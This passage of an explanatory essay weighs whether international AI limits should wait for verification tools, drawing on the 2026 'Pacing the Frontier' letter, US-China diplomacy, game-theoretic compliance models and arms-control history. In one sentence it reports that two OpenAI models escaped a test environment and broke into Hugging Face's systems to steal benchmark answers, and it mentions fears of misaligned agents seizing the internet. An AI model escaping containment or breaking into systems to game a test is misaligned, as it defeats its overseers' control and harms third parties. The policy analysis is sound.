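# Does Making AI Limits Wait for Verification Amount to Indefinite Delay?

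## What would it mean for AI limits to wait for verification, and who wants them to?

A binding limit on AI is a legal obligation on states to restrict some AI activity. Some proposals would cap the size of training runs, the long computations in which a developer builds a new model. Others would restrict automated AI research, the use of AI systems to develop better ones, for instance by forbidding it without human supervision. No such obligation binds the United States or China, whose companies build the world's leading models, and the people who want one disagree about whether limits or the tools for checking them should come first. Those who take the verification-first position think binding limits should not start until governments judge the tools ready. Those who take the limits-first position think limits should start with whatever checking is available now, and better tools can follow.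 If AI improves faster than the tools do, the choice of order may determine whether limits ever start.

### What a limit restricts, and how anyone would check it

Most ideas for checking AI limits start from compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast conversation *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said this is because chips are physical objects from a narrow supply chain, while anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimated that Nvidia designs about 90% of the world's AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of those, and big American cloud companies use around 70%. These are rough spoken estimates, and the supply chain may not stay this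 narrow because China is building up its own chip industry.

A compute threshold turns the physical fact into a rule. It either requires developers to declare training runs above a certain amount of computation or forbids those runs. The European Union's AI Act already requires declaration above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Suppose a treaty forbade runs above 10²⁶. A developer with 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would reach that limit in about 29 days. With 1,000 of the same chips, it would take nearly eight years. So a state that wanted to exceed the limit in a useful amount of time would need a very large building full of chips and the electricity to run them, which other states might notice. A threshold works less well for automated AI research, where the worry is what AI systems do with the chips rather than the size of any one run.

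Verification means gathering evidence about whether a party is keeping an agreement and judging whether it is. Trusting a state means accepting its promise without that evidence. Enforcement comes after verification and is whatever other states do to stop or punish a violator. An example from Fist illustrates the differences. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. An x-ray machine at a Soviet missile factory scanned rail cars as they left and measured the diameter of the missile inside, which was enough to tell a banned missile from a permitted one and revealed little else about the design. American officials still had to decide whether this evidence was good enough, and if a banned missile had turned up, they would have needed a separate means of enforcement.

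Verification is adequate when it is good enough for a government to accept the remaining risk. Instrument readings can help a government decide this but cannot settle it, because two governments with the same readings may accept different amounts of risk.

States can gather a good deal of evidence without anyone's permission through national technical means, which are their own ways of watching one another, such as satellites and intelligence. For AI, these would mostly find buildings, because a giant data center and its power lines are hard to hide during construction. Satellites can't show what the chips inside are computing. To learn that, a state needs on-site inspection, in which the inspected party admits people to its facilities and perhaps lets them leave equipment behind, like the x-ray machine. Egan named unaccounted-for chips as the hard part. A lot of compute is probably already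 in places that nobody tracks, and inspectors can only visit sites that someone has declared or found.

### Four things that can wait

An international limit on AI passes through stages, and a government could delay any of them until it has the verification tools it wants. The arguments for and against waiting look very different depending on the stage.

The earliest step that can be made to wait for verification is the talks themselves. At the end of August 2026, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV set terms for AI talks with the United States. Before any "substantive" discussion, Washington had to prove that American AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). This demanded proof before the negotiation in which the two sides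 would normally work out what proof to exchange. Within four weeks the two presidents had met and agreed on a standing dialogue, so either the condition was never firm or it did not hold for long.

States can also negotiate limits but wait for verification before signing them. Negotiators would then have a draft, and perhaps some joint technical work, but no state would have signed anything.

Treaties usually start to bind some time after states sign them, and states can sign a text whose obligations begin only once some condition is met. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force, because several states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Its monitoring network already exists, with about 300 stations in up to a hundred countries, by Fist's count, and can detect underground tests.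 Having the means to verify a treaty therefore doesn't guarantee that its full legal obligations will take effect. Even so, under the law of treaties, a state that has signed must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join, and Fist considers it a big success that no signatory has conducted a nuclear test.

Finally, a limit already in force can stay loose until verification tools improve. States might begin by forbidding runs above 10²⁷ operations, which only a few enormous sites could carry out, and tighten the limit to 10²⁶ when inspectors can account for smaller sites. Waiting does much less harm in this case, because some limit already applies. It is also compatible with the limits-first position.

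Strictly, the verification-first position is only that limits should not enter into force until they can be verified. Someone who holds it can still want talks this month and a signed agreement next year. But people who say "verification first" often don't say which stage should wait, and their critics tend to assume the worst, that everything must wait.

### Delays that end and delays that need not

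Whichever stage waits, the wait may or may not have a built-in end. The simplest end is a date, such as 1 January 2029, when the obligation begins whatever condition the tools are in. Negotiators could instead write a test of readiness. The limit might start once inspectors in a trial have found nine out of ten hidden training runs above the threshold, each within thirty days. These numbers are invented, but a test needs this kind of detail so that outsiders can tell whether the tools have passed and engineers know what to build. A treaty could also have both, with the limit starting on the date or when the tools pass the test, whichever comes first.

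A promise to start "when verification is adequate" sets neither a date nor a test. Adequacy is a government's own judgement about risk, so any government can say at any time that verification is not yet adequate, and nobody can prove it wrong. Only this kind of delay is strictly indefinite. A test so demanding that no tool will ever pass it has much the same practical effect, but other states can at least point to the wording and argue that the standard is absurd.

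The meaning of a call for verification first depends on which stage would wait and what would end the wait, and the best-known statement of 2026 leaves both open.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

That statement is "Pacing the Frontier", a short open letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. Pacing means deliberately slowing the improvement of the most capable AI, without necessarily stopping it. The signatories ask only that the US government back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of AI development that AI itself carries out. They reason that the companies think they may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They conclude that the world may need the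 option to gain time by slowing development, and that it currently lacks the means to do so.

The signatories are asking for tools, not for a slowdown. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), reprinted the text and endorsed it largely because of that distinction, which lets people sign even if they doubt that it is time to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they do not want a pause but want to be able to have one. The timing helped, because the letter followed OpenAI's disclosure, reported by Nolan, that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a benchmark.

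The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that 1,134 people signed the letter on the first day. A copy of that day's list, which the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier*, has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. The total had reached 1,324 when Willison (2026) checked at the start of August for *Open letters about AI development*. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. A tally by Andrew Trask, which Mowshowitz reproduced, suggests that only a small share of staff signed: 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. These percentages are approximate because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn. The letter is good evidence of what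 many senior people think but weak evidence about the workforce as a whole.

The signatories write that the tools are missing and ask for help building them, but they do not write that limits must wait until the tools exist, so the document is not quite verification-first. They also give no date and no test for when the work would be finished. That looseness let people with rather different views sign it. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that survival depends on coordinating to slow down. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for doing it. Jason Wolfe, a third OpenAI signatory, wanted credible, verifiable international coordination and called the work urgent because many experts think an explosive acceleration of AI is plausible within two years.

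### Who wants what to come first

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the effort as companies. OpenAI said that AI may one day speed up the development of new models so much that the world will have to pace it, and that it hopes to contribute to US-led work on the tools. Anthropic supported the letter and cited its own research on AI that improves AI as evidence of the need. Neither statement commits the company to accept a binding limit once the tools exist.

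Amodei went further in September. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) sets out a plan in three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this alone and at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way of such coordination.
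3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

Amodei adds that the steps need not come strictly in order. The whole plan relies on verification, but in the first step people with passes and log-ins do the checking, which requires no new invention. Checking is harder in the third step, which is between states that distrust each other. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet, and hopes that slowing down might give safety work another year or two. If international verification tools take longer than that to develop, they will come too late for the period that worries Amodei most.

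In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". The essay argues that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely if they take care. It instead proposes American legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. It also proposes coordinating with China while continuing to control exports to it. Amodei is therefore hard to classify as for or against waiting for verification, because he wants limits at home soon and limits between rivals to the extent that they can be verified.

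The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on technology's social effects, comes closest to a pure verification-first view. Its co-founder Tristan Harris argued in the podcast that the United States and China can agree on red lines only if they can first trust each other, and that the priority now is to build the technology that would make this possible. In his account of nuclear arms control, the instruments also came before the agreements. On this view, even signing an agreement has to wait for the technology to verify it. Egan, one of the guests, wants engineers to start before governments have agreed what to restrict, so that the tools are ready when they do. This saves time if the engineers guess correctly what the treaty will cover. A device that can tell training from ordinary use of a model would not help much with a treaty about AI systems doing research.

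In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) are more guarded about what engineers can promise. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, Scott Singer calls verification tools essential where trust is scarce, but describes the science behind them as "nascent". Singer says nobody yet knows which tools engineers can build or which would help governments most. Anton Leicht argues that the industry first has to agree on what "paced" development would mean, whether a ceiling on capabilities, a share of compute or something else, because until then there is nothing definite to verify.

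Other groups would not wait for the verification tools. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, proposes a pause before a deal. Its member Daniel Kokotajlo still welcomed the July letter and, as Mowshowitz records, became substantially more optimistic that people will choose wisely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI far beyond human ability could wipe out humanity, wants an international agreement to hold off such systems until someone can build them safely. MIRI's Nate Soares judged the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but still too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about a bridge as experts disagree about AI, the authorities would close it immediately. By that comparison, AI development would have to be shown to be safe before it continued, rather than continuing while better inspection tools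 are built. Others hold that human inspectors would be enough for a first set of limits, so there is no need to wait for new technology.

### Where the American and Chinese governments stand

All these people are trying to influence two governments, and neither has taken up their question. President Trump answered the September calls for a slowdown by saying that the United States leads China and should keep its lead. He told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins", as quoted in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

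On 14 September, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to a question about the proposals by saying that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance, and called for open and inclusive development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Guo did not raise the difficulty of checking a slowdown. The state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". China's specific grievance was that Amodei had used the same essay to urge Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the agency that people in Beijing would naturally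 wonder how they could cooperate on safety with a country that is cutting off their compute. Singer thinks the refusal probably reflects the current rivalry and may soften as Chinese companies see dangerous behavior in their own models.

Ten days later, at the White House, President Xi told Trump that the two countries had more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete, and that they should prevent misuse and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). The meeting produced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match almost word for word, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name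 for it. Neither passage mentions a limit on AI or a way of checking one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November but came no closer to agreeing on rules for AI. Trump opposed global regulation and warned that it could hamper innovation, while Xi repeated the call for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", as Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) describes it. The nearest thing to a limit on AI emerged a day later, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent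 said in a television interview that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If that understanding ever became a treaty obligation, it would be hard to verify, because satellite images cannot show whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it.

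Neither government made limits depend on verification in these statements. Trump objected to international rules as such, and Chinese officials objected to a slowdown they saw as containment. Better verification tools would not remove either objection, though they might change what each side thinks it could safely agree to. Neither Washington nor Beijing has wanted a limit so far, so no government has had to cite the lack of verification as its reason for refusing one.

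## What happens to a limit that nobody can check?

Suppose two countries with equally good AI agree to halve the speed at which they improve it, and neither can check on the other. If one keeps the agreement and the other cheats, after two years the first will have made one year's worth of progress and the second will have made two. Without the agreement they would still be level. The basic case for verification first is that a limit nobody can check may leave the country that obeys it worse off than no limit would. A government that expects this will either refuse to sign or sign and cheat.

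The agreement can fail even if neither government planned to cheat. If each suspects the other of working in secret, each has a reason to start its own secret program as insurance, which would make both suspicions correct. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says that whether states can agree on AI at all may therefore depend on how well each can tell if the others are complying.

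### How much checking makes cheating a bad bet

A short calculation shows how good the checking has to be. Write G for what a state gains if it cheats and nobody notices, L for what it loses if others catch it, and p for the probability that they do. Count compliance as zero. A state that cheats then gets, on average,

(1 − p) × G − p × L.

Complying is the better choice when this is below zero, which rearranges to

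p > G / (G + L).

If G is 100 and L is 25, p must exceed 100/125, or 80%, to deter cheating. At a detection rate of 70%, a state that cheats still gains 12.5 on average. If L is 100, p only has to exceed 50%. If other states would do little more than protest, so that L is 5, p has to exceed about 95%.

Strong penalties can therefore make up for weak inspections, and vice versa. With AI, however, G may be enormous. Some people think the first country to build AI far beyond human ability could permanently dominate all the others. If that makes G 10,000 while the worst available punishment is still 100, p has to exceed 99%, and it is hard to imagine inspectors promising that. They would also have to detect the cheating before the state became dominant, because afterward it would have little to fear from punishment.

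This crude model treats a government as a single rational decision-maker and leaves out the scientists and officials who might refuse to take part or tell a foreign government about the cheating. It also depends on what the would-be cheat believes p to be, which may differ from its real value. But it shows why someone can strongly want AI limits and still not want to start them without inspectors.

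### When the cheat endangers itself

The discussion so far has treated the rival's behavior as fixed. When both sides are choosing, they may face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cheating whatever the other does. Both can then be expected to cheat, even though both would prefer that neither did. Or they may face an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if the other shows restraint and wants to race only if the other is racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

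Which game from game theory best describes the AI race depends largely on how much a country has to fear from its own AI. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a simple model. A state that builds superintelligence either controls it and wins, or loses control and causes a catastrophe for everyone, itself included. If the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, racing alone stops being attractive once the risk of losing control passes 10%. That threshold falls to 1% if the catastrophe is 99 times as bad, and rises to 50% if the two are equal in size.

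The algebra is the same as in the compliance formula, with the catastrophe in place of the penalty. Unlike an ordinary penalty, the catastrophe can occur even if nobody is watching.

Some illustrative numbers show how the game changes. Let winning be worth 100, losing to the rival −100 and catastrophe −900, and let each side have an even chance of winning if both race. A state's average payoff in the post's model is then:

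| What the two states do | 5% risk of losing control | 20% risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 0 | 0 |
| This state races alone | +50 | −100 |
| Both race | −45 | −180 |
| This state restrains itself while its rival races | −140 | −260 |

At a 5% risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state does better by racing whether its rival shows restraint (+50 rather than 0) or races (−45 rather than −140). At a 20% risk, it is an assurance game. A state does better by showing restraint if its rival does too, but if it expects its rival to race, it should still race, because −180 is better than −260.

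Suspicion is therefore still dangerous at a 20% risk, though less so. With these payoffs, a state should restrain itself if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. At a 12% risk, just high enough to make this an assurance game, it needs to be more than 81% confident. The post concludes that a treaty would not strictly need enforcement once both sides were sure of each other, and that "the hard part is verification and assurance". Checking then has to reassure a partner who would rather comply, which is easier than deterring one who would rather cheat.

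The same risk of losing control also lowers the chance of detection that the compliance formula requires, provided that whoever catches the cheat stops the project in time. With L still at 25 and no risk of losing control, the average gain from undetected cheating (G) is 100, and the chance of detection must exceed 80%. A 5% risk lowers G to 50 and the required chance of detection to 67%. An 8% risk lowers them to 20 and 44%. At a 10% risk G is zero, and above that it is negative.

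Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a more elaborate model in which one state can be ahead of the other. They give racing a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers, and ask how bad the catastrophe must be, as a multiple of the value of winning safely, before a state prefers to pause. For two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that both states race if the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, the states are in an assurance game, where each prefers to pause only if the other does. The paper calls this the world of "Trust".

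They also find a less comfortable possibility, "Subversion", which can arise when one state is well ahead. The leader is frightened enough to pause, but the laggard races because the leader's caution is its one chance to overtake. A limit that nobody can check would suit that laggard. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a moratorium can be in a state's interest and still not be feasible, and they name the lack of verification as a separate obstacle.

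### Who thinks AI is which game

A limit that nobody can check is usually described as creating a prisoner's dilemma. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to both laboratories and countries, since any that slows alone risks defeat. Critics of a moratorium, such as the American Enterprise Institute, use similar reasoning to warn that an American pause would give China an enormous advantage. The institute noted that the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

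The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* gives a bleaker version. It places the United States and China in a "suicide region", where both understand that the technology is unsafe but fear the other getting it first even more. In the table's terms, their leaders may accept a considerable risk of catastrophe and still give more weight to losing to the rival.

Root (2026) starts with a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the two countries in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Adding sudden new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of striking first makes matters worse. Root finds possible conditions for cooperation only after adding risks that both countries share, such as misuse or AI whose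 goals conflict with those of its builders. The prospects for cooperation in this analysis therefore also depend on how dangerous the AI is to the country that builds it.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are self-contradictory. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states put survival first, then a race risks war between great powers and loss of control over the AI. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, their term for the assurance game, and that cooperation is the sound strategy.

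Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that both countries have a vital interest in avoiding a race, and doubt that China has yet entered one. They respond to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead and then use part of it to work on safety. His plan depends on China not attacking before the lead became decisive, and on Washington caring enough about safety to give up some of its lead. They see little sign of such concern in the current administration.

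Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival. Leaders' choices depend on the risk they perceive and how they feel about losing the race. The evidence of rising concern that Roussel and colleagues collect mostly concerns people other than leaders: researchers' open letters, a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. President Trump sounded like someone in a prisoner's dilemma when he said that whoever wins AI wins.

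Two governments might also have different incentives because they disagree about the risk. If Beijing put it at 20% and Washington at 5%, then with the payoffs in the table, Beijing would want to comply as long as Washington did, but Washington would want to cheat. The stability of an agreement therefore depends on how tempted the more confident side is to break it. Leaders' interests also don't always match their countries'. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that for an aging decision-maker, getting superintelligence soon could mean living almost forever, which makes winning worth much more.

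The size of the violation also matters. A country that agreed to a limit of 10²⁶ operations and secretly used 2 × 10²⁶ would get a somewhat better model and probably run little extra danger of losing control. So small violations can remain a prisoner's dilemma even among governments that are terrified of superintelligence. The assurance game describes an all-out dash for superintelligence better than it describes small violations, and small violations can be enough to make a limit collapse.

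How much a country gains by cheating also depends on whether it is ahead or behind. *America First*, an essay of August 2026, asks whether the United States could slow down alone, on the grounds that only one country can produce a frontier model. The case for a global deal assumes that China might otherwise overtake the United States. If the American lead is large, a modest Chinese violation would only narrow it, while a modest American violation would widen it, so Beijing has as much reason as Washington to want inspectors.

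### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

Cold War governments several times accepted arms limits that they could barely check or could not check at all. Of these, the Biological Weapons Convention is the strongest evidence against starting without verification. It opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975, and forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it set up no inspectorate. A country that suspected another of violating it could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

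The United States was risking less than this suggests. President Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for other countries, partly because officials thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. Signing the treaty made that decision a legal obligation.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons program. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes. Together with military laboratories, these institutes employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American officials suspected the truth and said so publicly the next year, but could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale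 of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect.

The lack of checking doesn't fully explain this. The Soviet program was decades older than the treaty, and a government that wanted the weapons so much might well have kept them and refused to sign anything that required inspections. But the lack of inspections made cheating less risky. A plant that can make vaccines looks much like one that can make weapons, so satellites were of little help, and exposure was most likely to come from an accident or a defector. In the formula, p was low for many years and L was not much higher.

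Suspicion also played a part. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, defected in 1992 and later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He says he stopped believing this only after touring American sites in December 1991. This is one man's memoir, and he had reasons to present himself well. If it is accurate, similar visits in the 1970s might have removed one of the program's justifications, though they probably would not have ended the program. States later tried to add a system of checks to the treaty, but the effort failed in 2001.

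### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. The pledges were voluntary, and no inspectors checked compliance. Other states could detect a large explosion in the atmosphere from abroad, so no country could secretly carry out a major series of tests above ground. Small underground explosions were harder to detect, and preparations for a test were harder still.

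The moratorium ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union began a series of more than 40 tests in two months, including one of 58 megatons. In a broadcast address, the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), President Kennedy said the Soviet Union had been secretly preparing for many months while American and British diplomats negotiated in good faith.

This was one party's account, and it left some things out. President Eisenhower had declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing as long as it gave notice. France, which had made no pledge, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet government announced that it would resume testing just before the first explosion of its new tests. So although it had prepared in secret, it openly broke a promise that had already weakened.

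Even by Kennedy's account, the Soviet Union did not gain nuclear superiority. It did gain warheads that were lighter for their power, and enough data to keep its laboratories busy for two or three years. That fall it carried out 14 tests of about a megaton or more, which brought its total for tests of that size to 30. The United States had carried out 20 before the moratorium, so the Soviet Union went from four behind to ten ahead in two months. The number of tests is a poor measure of military strength, but Kennedy argued that another Soviet series could become dangerous if the West did not answer it.

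Kennedy authorized underground tests within days of the first Soviet tests, but American atmospheric tests could not begin until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet ones. He explained that nobody can keep the best scientists concentrating on an experiment that may never happen, or hold large laboratories on standby until another country breaks its word. A country that keeps its promise in good faith therefore loses some of its ability to start again, as well as the work it gives up.

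Inspectors at the Soviet test sites might have seen the preparations and shortened this head start, but they could not have made the Soviet government want to keep refraining from tests at the height of a crisis over Berlin. The lack of inspection better explains why the resumption was such a surprise than why the Soviet Union resumed testing.

The experience of a limit that nobody could check also led the United States to make verification a condition for the next one. Kennedy promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". Four weeks later, in *Statement by the President on Nuclear Test Inspection*, Kennedy (1962) demanded an international organization to run seismic stations, with the power to make a limited number of on-site inspections and establish whether a tremor was an earthquake or a bomb.

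But Kennedy was more flexible than he sounded. In *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963), he repeated that the United States would not accept another indefinite moratorium, but he also postponed underground tests while treaty talks continued. The test program would stay ready to resume at any time, although less than a year earlier he had called that kind of readiness impossible. Evidently it was possible for a short period, and he was willing to stop without inspections if he could start again when he liked.

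### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons, the short-range ones for use on battlefields and at sea. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar pledges eight days later. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin confirmed and somewhat expanded the Soviet pledges on behalf of newly independent Russia.

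NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, describes the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 and 1992 as reciprocal unilateral commitments. They bound the two sides politically but not legally, and neither could verify the other's compliance. They still led to the withdrawal of perhaps 17,000 weapons, the deepest reduction in nuclear arsenals to date. But without verification, it is hard to know how fully each side complied. American officials have since said that Russia did not do everything it promised, and there are no agreed inspection records to settle the matter.

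Here the two countries limited their weapons without verification, and its absence may have helped. The treaty on long-range weapons that they had signed that July, which included detailed inspections, had taken nine years to negotiate, and in the fall of 1991 there was no time for another negotiation that long. Hardliners had just attempted a coup in Moscow, the Soviet Union was breaking up, and its short-range weapons were spread across republics that were about to become separate countries. Both governments feared that some would be lost or stolen. Keeping the weapons had become dangerous for the Soviet Union itself, so G was probably negative for many of them, and Gorbachev had reason to bring them home whatever Bush did.

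The United States also had little to lose if Russia cheated, because it still had thousands of long-range weapons. Both conditions made trust low-risk. The case is encouraging for AI limits only if leaders come to see their own most advanced AI the way Moscow saw its scattered warheads. The two countries also restrained themselves in parallel rather than under a binding limit.

### Is a broken limit worse than none?

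A government that keeps a limit and then discovers that its rival has not is usually worse off than if there had been no limit. In the table, restraining oneself while the rival races is the worst outcome in both columns. But a government has to decide whether to sign before it knows what its rival will do. If it would keep any limit it signed, and the alternative is an open race, then at a 20% risk of losing control, signing is better on average when the rival is more than 31% likely to comply. At a 5% risk, the threshold is 68%. The more dangerous the technology is to everyone, the less certain a government needs to be about its rival before a limit is worth trying. This runs against the common intuition that higher stakes always call for stricter verification, and it holds only if the danger comes from the AI itself rather than from the rival who owns it.

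These calculations leave out time, which is most of what a temporary limit can provide. The moratorium gave almost three years without American, British or Soviet tests, and Kennedy said that the arms race is held in check when all the nuclear powers refrain from testing. It also gave the Soviet Union a head start, though by Kennedy's own assessment not superiority. That looks like a reasonable trade, even though the moratorium ended badly and made the next agreement harder to reach.

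The Biological Weapons Convention is a less favorable case. It did not restrain the Soviet Union, and the United States had already restrained itself before the treaty. It did give other governments a legal basis for demanding that Russia shut the program down, and it may have discouraged some countries from starting one. But the Soviet Union had years to build biological weapons, and the countries that complied could not respond with their own. The United States could tolerate this because it had nuclear weapons to fall back on, but a country facing a rival with superintelligence might have no such fallback.

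AI differs from nuclear testing in another way that favors the side that cheats. After a successful Soviet test, people still had to spend years turning the data into weapons. If AI is doing much of the research, a better model helps build the next one, and a six-month lead may grow without any further cheating. Amodei hopes that slowing down might give safety work another year or two, and a limit that held for 18 months and then collapsed would largely achieve that. But it would be a poor trade if one side had spent those months secretly automating its research.

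The side that kept to the limit might recover faster than the United States did in 1961. Under most pacing proposals, AI companies would go on running their existing models and doing permitted research, so they would keep their chips running and their engineers employed. A government that discovered a violation could probably let its companies restart large training runs within weeks. That would be quick enough after a breach like the Soviet test series, which was public from the start, but not after one that stayed hidden until someone defected.

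## How early must cheating be detected?

If inspectors discover a violation, other states still have to respond, and their response only helps if it comes before the violator is too far ahead to stop. So a government deciding whether to accept an AI limit needs to know both how likely its inspectors are to find a secret project and how soon they would find it.

The strategist Fred Iklé made this point in January 1961 in his essay "After Detection—What?". Negotiators in Geneva had spent two years arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests, and Iklé thought the debate was neglecting what would happen after a violation was found. He wrote that a state would still cheat if it thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*). He had worked out the argument a year earlier in a RAND memorandum, *The Violation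 of Arms-Control Agreements: Deterrence vs. Detection* (1960).

Iklé doubted that most reactions would hurt a violator much. He thought world opinion was weak because people soon forget, and that the injured country might not want to endanger its other policies over a violation that had already happened. The injured country could take what he called restorative measures, which return the military situation to what it would have been without the agreement. But he argued that a state that expects nothing worse has little reason not to cheat, since it gains if it goes undetected and is no worse off if it is caught. He thought punitive measures would deter better, but the country imposing them would have to pay for a bigger military and risk a fiercer arms race.

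With AI, a cheater's odds could be even better, because restarting the halted training runs may not be enough to catch up with a violator that has been automating its research. The p in the compliance formula therefore has to be the probability that cheating is detected in time.

### How nuclear inspectors decide how often to look

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has had to quantify how early it must detect cheating. It starts with the amount of material that might be enough for a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. It then estimates the conversion time, or how long a state would need to turn that material into finished metal parts for a weapon. These estimates are deliberately pessimistic. The agency assumes that the state has already built every facility it needs, practiced with substitute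 materials, and made and tested the rest of the bomb.

The closer the material is to a weapon, the more often inspectors need to check it. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, sets out the agency's goals for how quickly it should detect a diversion:

| What the state diverts | Time to make weapon parts | Goal for detecting the diversion |
|---|---|---|
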